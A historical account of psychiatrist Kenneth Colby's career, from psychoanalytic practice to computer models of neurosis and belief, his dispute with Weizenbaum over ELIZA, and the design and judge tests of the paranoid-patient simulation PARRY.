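# Kenneth Mark Colby: psychoanalyst and AI researcher at Stanford and UCLA

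## Medical training, psychoanalytic practice and the first books, 1920–1960

Kenneth Mark Colby (1920–2001) was an American psychiatrist who began as a psychoanalyst and spent most of the rest of his career writing computer programs about mental disorders. He is best known for PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that answered a psychiatrist's typed questions as a paranoid patient might. He came to computers fairly late. By 1960 he had published four books on psychotherapy and psychoanalysis and had become dissatisfied with psychoanalytic methods.

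### Psychoanalysis, and what it means to simulate a mind

Psychoanalysis is a theory of the mind and a treatment, which Sigmund Freud, a physician in Vienna, developed together from the 1890s. According to the theory, people have wishes, many of them sexual or aggressive, that they cannot accept. They keep these wishes out of awareness through defences, habits of thought that block, disguise or redirect a wish. A man who cannot bear to be angry with his father might forget their quarrels, or pick a fight with his employer instead. Often the result is a compromise between wish and defence that the person can live with. Freud's followers called the lack of such a compromise a conflict, and traced neurosis to it. Neurosis is the older psychiatric term for distress such as anxiety, a phobia or an obsession in someone who has not lost contact with reality.

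The treatment depends on free association. Beit-Hallahmi (1968) quotes Freud's 1904 description in *The Effects of High and Average Problem Admission*, a psychology thesis that reviews research on the technique. The patient lies on a couch with the analyst behind and follows a "basic rule" to say everything that comes to mind. The analyst listens for conflicts the patient is unaware of and offers interpretations, which are statements about what the patient may be wishing for or warding off.

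To simulate a mind, a researcher writes a theory of some mental process as a computer program. The program contains symbols that stand for beliefs, wishes or feelings, and rules for changing them. The researcher enters an input, such as a question, runs the program, and compares the output with what a person says or does. One attraction of this method is that the researcher has to spell out steps that a prose theory can leave out. A theorist may write that fear makes people change the subject, but a programmer has to decide how much fear, and which new subject. A good match between program and person shows that the rules are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that people use the same rules, since quite different programs can give the same answers. As late as 1974, in *Computer Simulation of Paranoia*, a book proposal for the publisher Pergamon, Colby called the use of simulation models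 to express theories a relatively new method in the behavioural sciences.

### Training and practice

The sources disagree about Colby's birthplace. The University of California's *In Memoriam Kenneth Mark Colby*, by James Spar and Michael McGuire, gives Waterbury, Connecticut, as does Saxon's (2001) New York Times obituary, *Kenneth Colby, 81, Expert in Artificial Intelligence, Is Dead*. On the form he completed for Pergamon, Colby himself put Naugatuck, a smaller town next to Waterbury, and the date 12 January 1920. His own answer is probably the better one.

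Colby graduated from Yale in 1941 and from its medical school in 1943. The memorial and the obituaries contain nothing about the next eight years, not even where he trained as a psychiatrist. In 1951 he was a clinical associate at the San Francisco Institute of Psychoanalysis. Spar and McGuire write that he practised psychoanalysis for the first several decades of his career, which is hard to reconcile with their own statement that he joined Stanford's computer science department in the early 1960s. *Kenneth M. Colby; Psychiatrist Was Computer Therapy Pioneer* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) gives 20 years of psychiatric practice, which fits the dates better.

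### *A Primer for Psychotherapists*

Colby (1951) wrote *A Primer for Psychotherapists* to teach physicians who were about to see their first psychotherapy patients how to behave during sessions. He assumed that they already knew the theory or would learn it from Otto Fenichel's standard textbook, which he advised them to read very slowly and in small doses.

Colby had modest expectations of psychotherapy, including psychoanalysis. He called it "repair work" and said that a mended garment is never as good as a new one. Someone who recovers from a depression may come back later with a phobia, just as a person may need treatment for pneumonia one year and a fracture another. Colby also told beginners to leave alone whatever a patient wanted to keep, unless it was bound up with the symptoms. A devout patient with an anxiety neurosis was entitled to treatment that did not try to change his or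 her religion, and a homosexual man could be treated for a phobia without any attempt to change his orientation.

The underlying theory is Freud's, in a rather mechanical form. Outside events and inner wishes raise tension in the mind, which then tries to reduce it. It can discharge the tension by satisfying the wish, bind it with a defence, or do some of each. In a neurosis the compromise fails, and symptoms follow. A therapist can do little about the biological source of a wish, so Colby focused treatment on the defence. As the patient talks, the therapist tries to identify one important conflict, then draws attention to the defence and to the anxiety, guilt or shame that keeps it in place. Colby argued that once patients see that these motives date from childhood, they are free as adults to give up the defence.

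Two kinds of behaviour guide the therapist. Transference is the patient's unwitting habit of treating the therapist as an important figure from childhood, and resistance is any defence that works against the therapy. Freud had said that any treatment which handles these two is psychoanalysis, and Colby conceded that his theory was psychoanalytic. His practice differed from psychoanalysis mainly because there was less time. Patients came less often and over a shorter period, the therapist asked more questions, and ordinary conversation replaced much of the free association. A psychotherapist would also use reassurance and guidance to strengthen some defences that an analyst would try to remove.

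Colby was blunt about which patients a therapist should accept. His ideal patient was between sixteen and fifty, of at least average intelligence, articulate, reasonably successful at work or socially, and able to look at himself with some detachment. The worst prospect had only physical complaints, seldom reflected, and perhaps had a speech or hearing handicap or spoke another language. This is sensible advice for using limited time, but it makes a therapist's successes hard to interpret, because the ideal patients have a good chance of improving with anyone's help or with none.

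Much of the book consists of small practical situations. In one, a woman comes thirty-five minutes late to two interviews in a row, leaving fifteen minutes of each, and is half an hour late for the next. She explains that she forgot once and had trouble with the bus the other time. In a friendly tone, the therapist suggests that lateness might express some feeling about the treatment. When she asks whether he means that she does not want to come, he answers that it could be that or something else, and asks what she thinks. Colby wanted to bring her attitude to therapy into the open so that the two of them could discuss it. The therapist leaves her room to disagree, but the procedure gives neither of them a way to check whether his guess is right.

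The chapter *Behavior During the Interview* is equally specific. If a patient weeps, the therapist waits, without touching the patient or ending the session. The therapist may smoke. Patients may say anything they like, but there are limits on what they may do, and Colby dismissed the completely permissive therapist as "a polite myth". He advised against taking notes during the hour, because writing distracts the therapist from listening and nobody can tell in advance which remarks will matter. If the clinic wanted notes for its files, he thought a few sentences written afterwards were enough. The chapter does not discuss how reliably such notes record what happened, a question that occupied him a great deal later.

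Colby was critical of his own medical education. He thought medical school taught students to take an interest in diseases at the expense of the people who had them. He described how teachers had briefly shown a man with terminal pancreatic cancer to two groups of students. The senior medical students talked about his jaundice readings and the spread of the tumour, while the college students saw that he was dying.

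The *Psychoanalytic Quarterly*, one of the profession's main journals, published a four-page review of the *Primer* by Kairys (1952). Half a century later, Spar and McGuire wrote in a memorial that many people still thought it the best introduction of its kind. Praise in a memorial is often generous, but there are other signs that the book lasted. Miller (1980) still took a working definition from it for a New York doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Study of the Amplifying Power of Verbal Interventions*, and the International Psychotherapy Institute reissued it as an electronic book in 2015.

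### Repairing Freud's idea of energy

In 1951 Colby showed little unease about the theory behind his work. He assured readers of the *Primer* that all his recommendations were well founded in a "logically uniform theoretical system" as well as in practical experience. The following year Colby (1952) summarised three British papers on the scientific testing of psychoanalytic findings for the *Psychoanalytic Quarterly*. Journals routinely assign such summaries, so this one shows only that he knew the debate.

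His second book, *Energy and Structure in Psychoanalysis* (1955), addressed a weakness in psychoanalytic theory. Freud had described psychic energy as a quantity that builds up, attaches to ideas and drains away, and the *Primer* had used this picture to explain tension. Physicists can measure energy and track it as it changes form, but nobody had a unit for psychic energy or could say how it related to the chemical energy that a brain uses. Psychoanalysts used "structure" to mean the lasting parts of the mind: the id, the source of wishes; the ego, which deals with reality and runs most of the defences; and the superego, or conscience.

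Ruff (1956), in *A critique of Kenneth Mark Colby's energy and structure in psychoanalysis*, summarised Colby's aims. Critics often attacked psychoanalysis because its concept of energy conflicted with that of other sciences. Colby accepted the basic postulates but redefined them using a modern view of energy, and he proposed a different model of psychic structure to clarify how energy and structure were related. The new definitions might resolve the conflict with physics, but they would not provide a way to measure what went on in a patient, and they left Freud's claims about wishes and defences largely unchanged.

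Colby soon took the argument about psychic energy outside his profession, debating Karl Lashley, a psychologist famous for his search for the physical traces of memory in the brains of rats. Their ten-page *An exchange of views on psychic energy and psychoanalysis* (Colby and Lashley, 1957) appeared in *Behavioral Science*, the new journal that had also printed Ruff's critique.

### The sceptic as experimenter

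In the title of his short book *A Skeptical Psychoanalyst* (1958), Colby presented himself as a doubter who still belonged to the profession. To explain his disenchantment, Spar and McGuire use a passage in which he describes clinical reports as inseparable mixtures of fact and invention. They place it before the events of 1961, but Colby wrote it in the 1980s, when he was arguing that psychoanalysis was not a science at all, so it may not reflect his doubts in 1958.

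In *Experiment on the effects of an observer's presence on the Imago system*, Colby (1960) started from the difficulty of studying psychoanalysis by experiment or describing it in numbers. The relationship between analyst and patient is private and intricate, and the analyst, who has responsibilities to the patient, is not free to alter the treatment for a test. With so many variables uncontrolled, nobody could tell which of them produced a given effect.

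Colby isolated one feature of the psychoanalytic situation, the analyst's presence. In an experimental imitation of that situation, he compared what people said in free association with and without an observer in the room. In psychoanalytic usage, an imago is an inner picture of a person, usually a parent, that someone forms in childhood and carries into later relationships. The "imago system" of his title is the whole set of such pictures, and the subjects' references to people offered a way to study it. Beit-Hallahmi reports that subjects referred more to persons when the therapist was present and more to objects when the therapist was absent.

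If free association simply brought up whatever was in the patient's mind, a silent listener ought to make little difference to it, so the finding matters. But Beit-Hallahmi reports the direction of the effect and not its size, and having someone in the room may remind anybody of people, which would explain the effect without imagos. The solitary condition also may not have removed the listener, because someone had to count the references afterwards, and subjects who expect that are still, in a sense, talking to somebody. Beit-Hallahmi makes this point about such experiments in general, and cites two case studies in which patients showed transference with no therapist present.

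A second experiment tested the effect of what the analyst says. *On the Greater Amplifying Power of Causal-Correlative Over Interrogative Inputs on Free Association* (Colby, 1961) compared questions with causal-correlative remarks. These remarks connect two things, for instance that the speaker gets a headache whenever his brother visits. They drew out more talk than questions did.

Nearly twenty years later, Miller studied a similar question using recordings of real sessions by therapists in training. He measured how far patients continued on the topic the therapist had just raised. Patients continued least after questions of fact, which agrees with Colby's result. But they continued most after sympathetic remarks about their experience, and more after interpretations phrased as questions than after those phrased as statements. Whether a remark is a question may therefore matter less than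 what it is about. The settings differ too much for Miller's study to refute Colby's, but it suggests that Colby's result was narrower than his title implied.

Basic Books published his fourth book, *An Introduction to Psychoanalytic Research*, in 1960. Pfeffer (1962) reviewed the short, 117-page book for the *Psychoanalytic Quarterly*, so analysts evidently still considered him a colleague. The experiments are probably the best guide to the kind of research he wanted, in which the analyst would vary one feature of the analytic hour, hold the rest steady, and count what changed in the patient's talk.

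Colby seems not to have given up on psychoanalysis by 1960. He was still describing people's talk in terms of imagos, and he thought free association important enough to measure. His stated complaint was that the analytic situation resisted experiment and measurement, not that the theory was false. It is less clear when he began to think of computers as a remedy. According to the Los Angeles Times obituary, he had longed since the 1950s to use machines to treat the mentally ill, but the obituary was written with hindsight, and none of his four books has a computer in its title. According to Spar and McGuire, he became convinced that computer models offered a more scientific approach during a fellowship year at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences that began in 1961.

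## Computer models of neurosis and belief at Stanford, and the dispute with Weizenbaum, 1961–1976

Colby was a psychiatrist in private practice and held no university post when he took up his fellowship at CASBS. *Kenneth Colby*, his entry in the Center's list of former fellows, records him as unaffiliated for 1961–62. It also lists articles by him, including one from 1963 comparing men's and women's dreams in tribal societies and two from 1964 about computer programs with a neurosis.

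He stayed at Stanford to work on such programs, joining the computer science department, which was a division of mathematics until 1965. In 1967 the National Institute of Mental Health, the federal agency that funds psychiatric research, gave him a Career Research Scientist Award, which pays a scientist's salary for several years so that he can concentrate on research. The money probably mattered because Colby was not a professor at Stanford. *Artificial Paranoia*, a 1971 paper on PARRY that he wrote with Weber and Hilf, still listed him as a senior research associate.

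### A program with a neurosis

Colby published a first account of his neurosis program in 1963 and another, *Programming a computer model of neurosis*, with John Gilbert in 1964. The theory was much the same as in the *Primer*. To make it run on a computer, he expressed both wishes and the prohibitions against them as beliefs, in short sentences such as "I hate father". Each belief had a numerical charge that set how strongly it pressed for expression. He based the beliefs on a patient in psychoanalysis.

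Charge is the same psychic energy that Colby had tried to redefine in 1955. In a program it finally had a value, which fixed rules could raise or lower. But Colby chose the values himself, so the program did not measure anything in the patient.

Suppose that the program contains "I hate father" and "I must love father", both with a high charge. It selects "I hate father" for expression and searches its memory for related beliefs. When it finds "I must love father", it registers a conflict and raises a number that represents danger, Colby's counterpart of anxiety. The stronger the two beliefs, the higher the number. If the danger is slight, the program prints the belief unchanged. Otherwise, it applies one of several rewriting rules, each modelled on a Freudian defence. One rule changes the object, which might give "I hate the boss". Another weakens the verb. A third swaps subject and object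 to give "Father hates me", which Freud called projection. The program checks the new sentence for conflicts too, and prints it if the danger has fallen far enough. A disguised sentence relieves only part of the pressure to express the original belief, so that belief can come up again and need another disguise.

Colby had to decide when such a man would turn on his boss and when he would conclude that his father hated him, and nobody could tell from the program's output whether Colby's decisions were correct.

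In *Experimental Treatment of Neurotic Computer Programs*, his other 1964 paper, Colby treated the program by giving it the kind of statements a therapist might make, to see whether they reduced the conflict among its beliefs. In 1960 he had complained that an analyst could not alter a patient's treatment for the sake of a test. With a program, he could reset the same neurosis and try a different remark as often as he liked. However, a remark could help the program only in ways its rules already allowed. If a treatment worked, Colby learned something about the consequences of his theory, but he still needed patients to find out whether the theory was true.

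### Judging what to believe

The neurosis program altered beliefs because they were painful. People also accept and reject statements for more ordinary reasons, and by 1967 Colby was working on those. He described a belief system as a set of propositions that a person accepts, rejects or doubts, and that interact to determine what else the person believes. In *Computer simulation of change in personal belief systems*, Colby (1967) held that a computer program could serve as a model of such a system, but that models are not the same as theories. A theory might be that people reject whatever contradicts their firmest beliefs, whereas a program that models one person also needs that person's beliefs and some measure of how firm each one is.

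Colby's group got this material from interviews. They rewrote an informant's statements in a simplified English that the program could handle and weighted each statement by how strongly the informant believed it. They also needed rules of inference so that the program could connect beliefs expressed in different words.

To judge a new statement, the program searched for beliefs that supported or contradicted it, directly or through the rules, and combined their weights into a degree of credibility. Suppose the new statement is that Anna dislikes her children. The program already has a high-confidence belief that Anna often plays with them, and a rule that people who play with their children like them. Together these contradict the new statement, so it gets low credibility unless other beliefs support it.

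The hard part is finding the relevant beliefs. A person with thousands of beliefs does not go through them all before doubting a piece of gossip, and a computer in the 1960s could not search them all quickly. *Experiments with a Search Algorithm for the Data Base of a Human Belief System* (Colby, Tesler and Enea, 1969) addressed this problem. It was presented at the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held in Washington in May of that year. Colby's coauthors, Lawrence Tesler and Horace Enea, were programmers. Tesler later became well known for his work on text editing at Xerox and Apple.

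Colby and David Canfield Smith presented a second paper at the same conference, on dialogues between people and an artificial belief system. Their program took in information and answered questions at a terminal. It assigned a credibility to both the people who talked to it and their statements, and it started with strong beliefs from a source with high credibility. The dialogues showed that a program could accept or question new statements based on its existing beliefs, whereas a simpler program would store every sentence as fact.

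They did not show that the program doubted the same things as the person it modelled. The obvious check is to put the same new statements to the informant, but months of interviews about one's beliefs may well change them. Language was another obstacle, because somebody had to reduce what the informant said to sentences the program could use, and could easily lose the qualifications that made a belief characteristic of that person. Rating speakers by the beliefs they are challenging is also risky, because a program that trusts only people who agree with it will seldom learn that it is wrong. That may be a fair model of some people, but it is a poor way to acquire knowledge.

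### The Stanford therapy program

While he was modelling patients, Colby was also trying to automate the therapist. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966), a five-page preliminary communication in the *Journal of Nervous and Mental Disease*, described the resulting program. A patient typed sentences at a terminal, and the program searched them for key words and phrases and chose a matching reply. If it found none it could use, it encouraged the patient in general terms to continue. It did not understand the sentences in any ordinary sense, and it had nothing like the memory of beliefs that Colby was building for his simulated neurotic patient.

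Colby and his co-authors argued in the paper that a computer program could help relieve the shortage of therapists in mental hospitals. A time-shared computer, which serves many users at once, might handle several hundred patients an hour. They did not consider the program ready for clinical use. They thought that human therapists would still design and run such a system, and would become more efficient because they no longer had to treat one patient at a time.

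The best-known person to try the program was probably Andrei Yershov, a Soviet computer scientist who visited Stanford in 1965. McCorduck (2020), then an assistant to the Stanford AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum, recalled the visit in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*. Yershov typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home. The program answered, "Tell me about your family." With McCorduck and others watching, he then confided his worries about his wife and children. She came away convinced that a human mind and an artificial one had connected.

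A rule that answers any mention of home with a question about the family would have been enough to produce that reply. Still, the episode suggests that a person who knows perfectly well how computers work may confide in one. McCorduck does not say whether doing so made Yershov feel any better. He was also not the kind of patient Colby had in mind, since a distinguished scientist with ordinary family worries is much closer to the ideal patient of the *Primer* than to a long-term inmate of a state hospital.

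### Who took what from whom

McCorduck calls Colby's program "Doctor", which has caused confusion because people used the same name for a program by Joseph Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the program of that name, which searches a typed sentence for key words. These trigger rules for taking the sentence apart, and other rules then put together a reply. In his best-known example, a young woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA returns the clause with the pronouns changed. The rules came from a separate script. One script, DOCTOR, made ELIZA imitate a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients by reflecting their own words back to them.

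The ELIZA paper came out in January 1966 and the paper on the Stanford program in February. According to McCorduck, Weizenbaum was already complaining at about the time of Yershov's visit that Colby had "ripped him off" and that the Stanford program was just a version of ELIZA. Colby objected strenuously. He agreed that they had collaborated briefly but said that he had added real, if primitive, psychiatric skills and that these justified a new name. He also said that he was trying to make something of practical use and that Weizenbaum had done nothing to improve his toy.

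McCorduck is not a neutral witness. She writes that she agreed with Colby on the ethics of the program, and that her history of AI later made Weizenbaum her determined enemy. The letters that Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum exchanged in the *New York Review of Books* were openly hostile. Her memory for detail is also uneven. She describes the mid-1960s as a time before psychotropic drugs, although American hospitals had by then been using chlorpromazine for about a decade.

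Weizenbaum's 1963 paper on SLIP, a set of tools for handling lists of symbols within ordinary programming languages, provides better evidence from before the quarrel. In it he thanked Colby and Feigenbaum for their "continuing and generous advice and support". *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) reprints the acknowledgement in full. Weizenbaum also explained in the paper that some features of SLIP came from his attempts to build a symbol manipulator for behavioural scientists. He later wrote ELIZA with a version of SLIP, so Colby had helped to shape the tools before ELIZA existed for him to copy.

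Colby's influence may have gone further than the tools. Shrager also quotes Weizenbaum's hope, in the 1966 paper, that ELIZA would one day build a "belief structure" of the person talking to it and use this to detect rationalisations and contradictions. That is very close to Colby's research programme. It seems more likely that Weizenbaum picked up the idea from Colby than that he arrived at it by himself, since he had spent time with Colby, who was programming conflicts between beliefs.

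Weizenbaum gave Colby no part in ELIZA's origin when he spoke to the historian J. A. N. Lee at a *GE Computer Department Reunion* (1994). He said he had wanted to test some language-handling routines without first giving the computer much knowledge. He thought of a bartender, who can get by on sympathetic noises, and then of a psychiatrist. In his account, Colby came in only afterwards and saw ELIZA as the beginning of "automatic psychiatry". Because ELIZA already existed, Weizenbaum said, Colby could not very well do the same thing, so he did the opposite and simulated the patient.

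Weizenbaum's 1994 explanation of why Colby had not written another ELIZA cannot be quite right, since Colby had published a therapy program within weeks of ELIZA and had been simulating a neurotic patient since 1963. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the old accusation. Weizenbaum was speaking from memory after nearly thirty years, which may account for some of the confusion.

Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) introduced their history *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), which draws on archival papers at MIT, Stanford and UCLA, by stressing that ELIZA was a general system and DOCTOR was one script for it. They document at least five major versions of ELIZA between 1965 and 1968 or later, and other scripts for teaching mathematics and for psychiatric research. The later versions could run several scripts at once, and teachers used them at MIT and Harvard. Colby's remark that Weizenbaum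 had not improved his program is therefore wrong for ELIZA as a whole. It is fairer as a remark about therapy, since Weizenbaum did not want to improve the program for that purpose.

The charge of copying is harder to settle. An ELIZA transcript in the MIT archive is dated 22 March 1965, so the program was running well before either paper appeared, and Colby could have known about it through his collaboration with Weizenbaum. But he could not have taken the code from the 1966 article. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) point out in *ELIZA Reanimated* that Weizenbaum printed the DOCTOR script but not the program that ran it. They worked from a printout found among his papers in 2021. The code was written for MIT's time-sharing system and needed a good deal of repair before they got it running again in December 2024.

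Similar replies do not prove much either. In Weizenbaum's published conversation, ELIZA responds to a mention of the woman's mother by asking for more about her family. The Stanford program typed almost the same thing to Yershov, but this is an obvious question for a mechanical therapist. On the present evidence, Weizenbaum deserves credit for ELIZA's language processing, and Colby for seriously trying to turn such a program into a treatment. The idea of a typed conversation with a psychiatrist probably came out of their talks, and they may not have known themselves whose it was.

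### Whether a machine should be a therapist

Weizenbaum's second objection, which would stand even if Colby had invented everything himself, began with how people behaved towards ELIZA. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote his story of a secretary who had watched him write the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". McCorduck had seen Yershov respond in much the same way and thought it wonderful.

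Psychiatrists' enthusiasm also alarmed Weizenbaum. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston found in McCorduck's papers, he described many of them as "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop ELIZA for psychiatry. Colby was one of them. Weizenbaum preferred the group at Massachusetts General Hospital, who were cautious about clinical use. McCorduck mentions their work as similar to Colby's, but according to Shrager, they used ELIZA to hold one side of a conversation constant so that they could study how people communicate. ELIZA was a research instrument for them, much as the silent observer had been in Colby's 1960 experiment.

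Weizenbaum developed these worries into an argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Colby, Watt and Gilbert had described a human therapist as an information processor who follows decision rules. Weizenbaum asked what a psychiatrist who could write this must think he is doing when he treats a patient. He said he rejected computer therapists because they were immoral, not because they might be technically impossible. He thought a machine should not take over any human function that involves respect, understanding and love between people.

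John McCarthy, who headed the Stanford laboratory where Colby worked, wrote a harsh review of Weizenbaum's book. As Weizenbaum understood him, McCarthy had no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that a lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He wrote that many surgeons, after years of treating patients as objects to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that a computer therapist would necessarily lead patients to see themselves as objects, which he could not reasonably call a cure. He thought it would do even more damage to a culture's idea of what a human being is.

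Weizenbaum wanted human beings to listen to the troubles of other human beings. As McCorduck reports it, Colby replied that this was exactly his point, because no one was available to do it. A patient in a state hospital might, with luck, see a therapist once a month, and Colby asked whether such people should be left in anguish.

Colby's argument is stronger in the case of a patient who would otherwise get no help, provided that the program helps. He had no evidence for that in 1966, and a useless program is no better than a waiting list. It may be worse if it gives a hospital an excuse not to hire anyone. Weizenbaum had no evidence for his prediction either. People who confided in ELIZA seem to have treated the machine as a person, which is a different mistake from regarding oneself as a thing. Weizenbaum might have answered that the first mistake leads to the second, since someone who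 thinks a few rules can understand him may come to think that he consists of a few rules. That is possible, but neither man had studied whether it happens to patients.

A successful trial would not necessarily have ended the disagreement either. Colby asked what would happen to a particular patient with and without the machine. Weizenbaum also worried about people who would never use one but would live in a society that had come to regard listening as something a machine could do.

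By this time Colby had moved on to PARRY, and Weizenbaum attacked that work too. He sent the *Communications of the ACM*, the computing journal that had published ELIZA, a mock report of a program that accepted whatever anyone typed and never replied. Citing Colby in footnotes, he described it as a faithful simulation of infantile autism that would run equally well on a typewriter with no computer attached.

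## PARRY, the simulated paranoid patient, and its tests, 1971–1981

PARRY, the program that Weizenbaum mocked, played a hospital patient who thought the Mafia was out to get him. Colby used "paranoid" to describe a way of thinking, feeling and acting dominated by false beliefs that other people mean one harm. Psychiatrists often disagreed about diagnoses, but Colby and colleagues cited studies in which psychiatrists agreed 80 to 95 per cent of the time about whether a patient was paranoid. This agreement made paranoia a good subject for a model that psychiatrists would judge.

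### The humiliation theory

Colby came to think that paranoid people blame others to avoid humiliation. Faught, Colby and Parkison (1974) described the process in *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions, in a Model of Paranoia*. The person searches what others say for evidence that he is inadequate. When he finds some, he imagines accepting it. The humiliation he anticipates serves as a warning, so he imagines instead that somebody else is at fault. This brings no warning, and he acts on it. For example, if a doctor asks him whether he has visions, he may decide that the doctor is incompetent.

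This is close to projection, which Colby had already programmed as one of the defences of his simulated neurotic patient. *Motivation and Intensionality in a Computer Simulation Model* (Faught, 1977), a Stanford thesis that Colby supervised, credited Freud with the groundwork on defences. The group took its account of emotions largely from the psychologist Silvan Tomkins. But Colby rejected the psychoanalytic explanation of paranoia as love transformed into hate, and complained that earlier theories were too vague to test.

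The first version of PARRY, from 1971, contained only part of the theory. It treated humiliation as one of the harms a paranoid patient watches for, but it had no variable for shame and no step in which the patient considers a failing of his own and then blames someone else. Colby's group had added both by 1974. The best-known test of PARRY, in 1972, therefore used a version without the theory's central mechanism.

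### The postal clerk

Colby wrote the 1971 program with Sylvia Weber, a graduate student in computer science, and Franklin Dennis Hilf, a research associate. The neurosis program had drawn on a real patient, but this time they invented one. He is a 28-year-old single man who works as a post office clerk, lives alone and seldom sees his parents. He likes films and horse racing, and is sensitive about sex and about his looks, family, religion and education.

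A few months before the interview, the simulated patient accused a bookmaker of failing to pay a bet and beat him up. Afterwards it occurred to him that bookmakers pay the underworld for protection, and that this one might have him killed. He wants to tell his story, but only to someone he can trust, so he drops hints and watches how the interviewer responds.

The program had two versions. In the strong version, the patient had a set of delusions about the Mafia, and his emotions rose quickly. In the weak version, he was only suspicious.

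### How the 1971 program chose a reply

The interviewer typed a sentence, and before trying to answer it, the program searched it for any suggestion that the patient was mentally ill. It then looked for a reference to the Mafia or a related idea such as killing, for one of the patient's sensitive subjects, and for a "flare", Colby's term for a topic connected with the delusions. Finally, it looked for remarks about the relationship between the two speakers, including apologies and threats. A match at any of these stages could interrupt the current topic.

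The eight flares were weighted by how closely they related to the patient's fears. Each pointed to another, so that the conversation would drift towards the Mafia. In one interview, a question about hobbies led to horse races, then to betting, bookmakers and finally gangsters.

If these searches found nothing, the program checked the level of fear and then the level of anger. When fear was high, it answered a question by asking suspiciously why the interviewer wanted to know. In extreme cases it typed "Bye" and ended the interview. When anger was high and fear was not, it ignored the remark and attacked the interviewer. Otherwise, it tried to give a reasonable answer from its stored facts about the patient.

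Fear and anger each ran from 0 to 20. A physical threat raised fear, and an attempt to belittle or control the patient raised anger. The rule for both was:

new level = old level + rise × (20 − old level)

The rise was a fraction of the remaining distance to 20, and the fraction depended on the remark. An insult therefore added less when the patient was already angry. After each exchange, the program subtracted 1 from anger and 0.3 from fear.

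If anger and fear both start at 0, and two remarks in a row have a rise of 0.3 for each, the first remark takes both to 6. After the subtraction, anger is 5 and fear is 5.7. The second remark adds 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 to anger and 0.3 × 14.3 = about 4.3 to fear. After another subtraction, anger is 8.5 and fear is about 9.7. If the interviewer then sticks to harmless subjects, anger reaches 0 after nine exchanges and fear after thirty-three. Colby and colleagues said that they had chosen the numbers somewhat arbitrarily for this one imaginary man, and that the theory did not depend on them.

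Mistrust rose whenever fear or anger did. In the scanned paper, the formula for the increase multiplies the difference between 20 and the current level of mistrust by half of a quantity called VAR. VAR is probably the fractional rise in fear or anger, so that a rise of 0.3 would take mistrust from 0 to 3. If it were the current level of fear, a fear of 10 would take mistrust from 0 to 100 on a 20-point scale. Mistrust fell by only 0.05 after each exchange, towards a minimum that rose with every new scare or insult, so an interviewer could calm the patient but never fully regain his trust. Above a certain level of mistrust, a compliment made him angrier, and the program took ambiguous words as references to his delusions.

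PARRY had no grammar and relied on key words, much as ELIZA did. Colby and colleagues pointed out that this suited their subject, because a person looking for threats also tends to seize on a word and ignore its context. When the program could not interpret a sentence, it could return to its story. One interviewer asked whether the bookmaker had got even, and the program, which did not understand the question, replied, "No one has any power over gangsters." Most readers would take this for a bitter answer. Such replies are an ingenious way to hide a failure of language, but they make PARRY hard to test, since a judge cannot easily tell a symptom from a programming fault.

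The group drew its idea of how a sentence represents a concept from work by Roger Schank, a Stanford colleague who analysed language by its underlying meaning. Schank and Colby edited *Computer Models of Thought and Language* (1973), which included chapters on belief systems by Colby and by the psychologist Robert Abelson.

### Shame and the later versions

William Faught and Roger Parkison, research assistants at Stanford, worked with Colby on the 1974 version. One part recognised English by turning a sentence step by step into simpler patterns, which it compared with stored ones. It accepted partial matches, so it could cope with words it did not know. The other part chose the reply, using about 50 beliefs, 150 rules of inference, 12 intentions and three emotions: fear, anger and shame. The simulated patient's job was also changed from the post office to Sears.

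The beliefs were about the interview and the people in it, and the program scored the evidence for each from 0 to 10. The four especially dangerous beliefs were that the patient was dishonest, stupid, crazy or a loser. Ordinary questions could count towards them. If the doctor asked how the patient liked his job, the program added two points to the belief that he had a bad job. At ten points, it treated that belief as true and inferred that he was a loser.

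Support for any of the four beliefs raised shame. When shame passed a threshold, the program entered what Faught and colleagues called the paranoid mode. It replaced the damaging belief with another, generally that something was wrong with the interviewer. It then partly reduced shame and chose a strong reaction, such as an insult, a lie or a withdrawal. From then on, shame could not fall below half its highest level, which made another episode more likely.

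In their sample interview, the doctor tells the patient that he seems very sick, and shame rises sharply. A little later the doctor asks whether he needs psychiatric treatment, which sets off the paranoid mode. The patient does not want to talk about it, and the program concludes that the doctor is abnormal. When the doctor asks how he feels, the patient replies that he is perfectly fine, which is a lie according to the notes to the interview.

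This version was a much better statement of the theory, because a reader could trace an angry reply back through the rules to a particular belief. The 1971 program had mixed normal and paranoid processes. Faught went further in a third version, PARRY3, which had no special mechanism for paranoia. He tried to produce the paranoid replies with the same rules of motivation that produced the normal ones.

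### What the judges could tell

Before any formal test, 25 psychiatrists interviewed the 1971 program, and 23 of them called it paranoid. The other two thought it was brain-damaged because of its trouble with language. Colby and colleagues considered these interviews too informal to be strong evidence. Nobody had yet shown that psychiatrists could distinguish paranoid patients from others by teletype alone.

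In *A resemblance test for the validation of a computer simulation* (Russell, Colby and colleagues, 1971), Sylvia Weber (later Russell), Colby, Hilf and the statistician Helena Kraemer next asked judges to rate the degree of paranoia in interviews with real paranoid patients and with versions of the program. They found a satisfactory resemblance between the two groups of interviews. Because the judges did not know that a computer was involved, the test could show that the program's replies seemed paranoid, but not whether the judges would have recognized the program as a machine.

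In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) tested whether judges could tell a paranoid patient from the program. Eight psychiatrists who did not know about the program each interviewed it and a patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf then mailed a pair of transcripts by the same interviewer to each of 100 psychiatrists, chosen at random from a professional directory, and asked which was the patient. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51 per cent) were right. In case psychiatrists knew too little about computers, Colby and Hilf also wrote to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48 per cent) were right.

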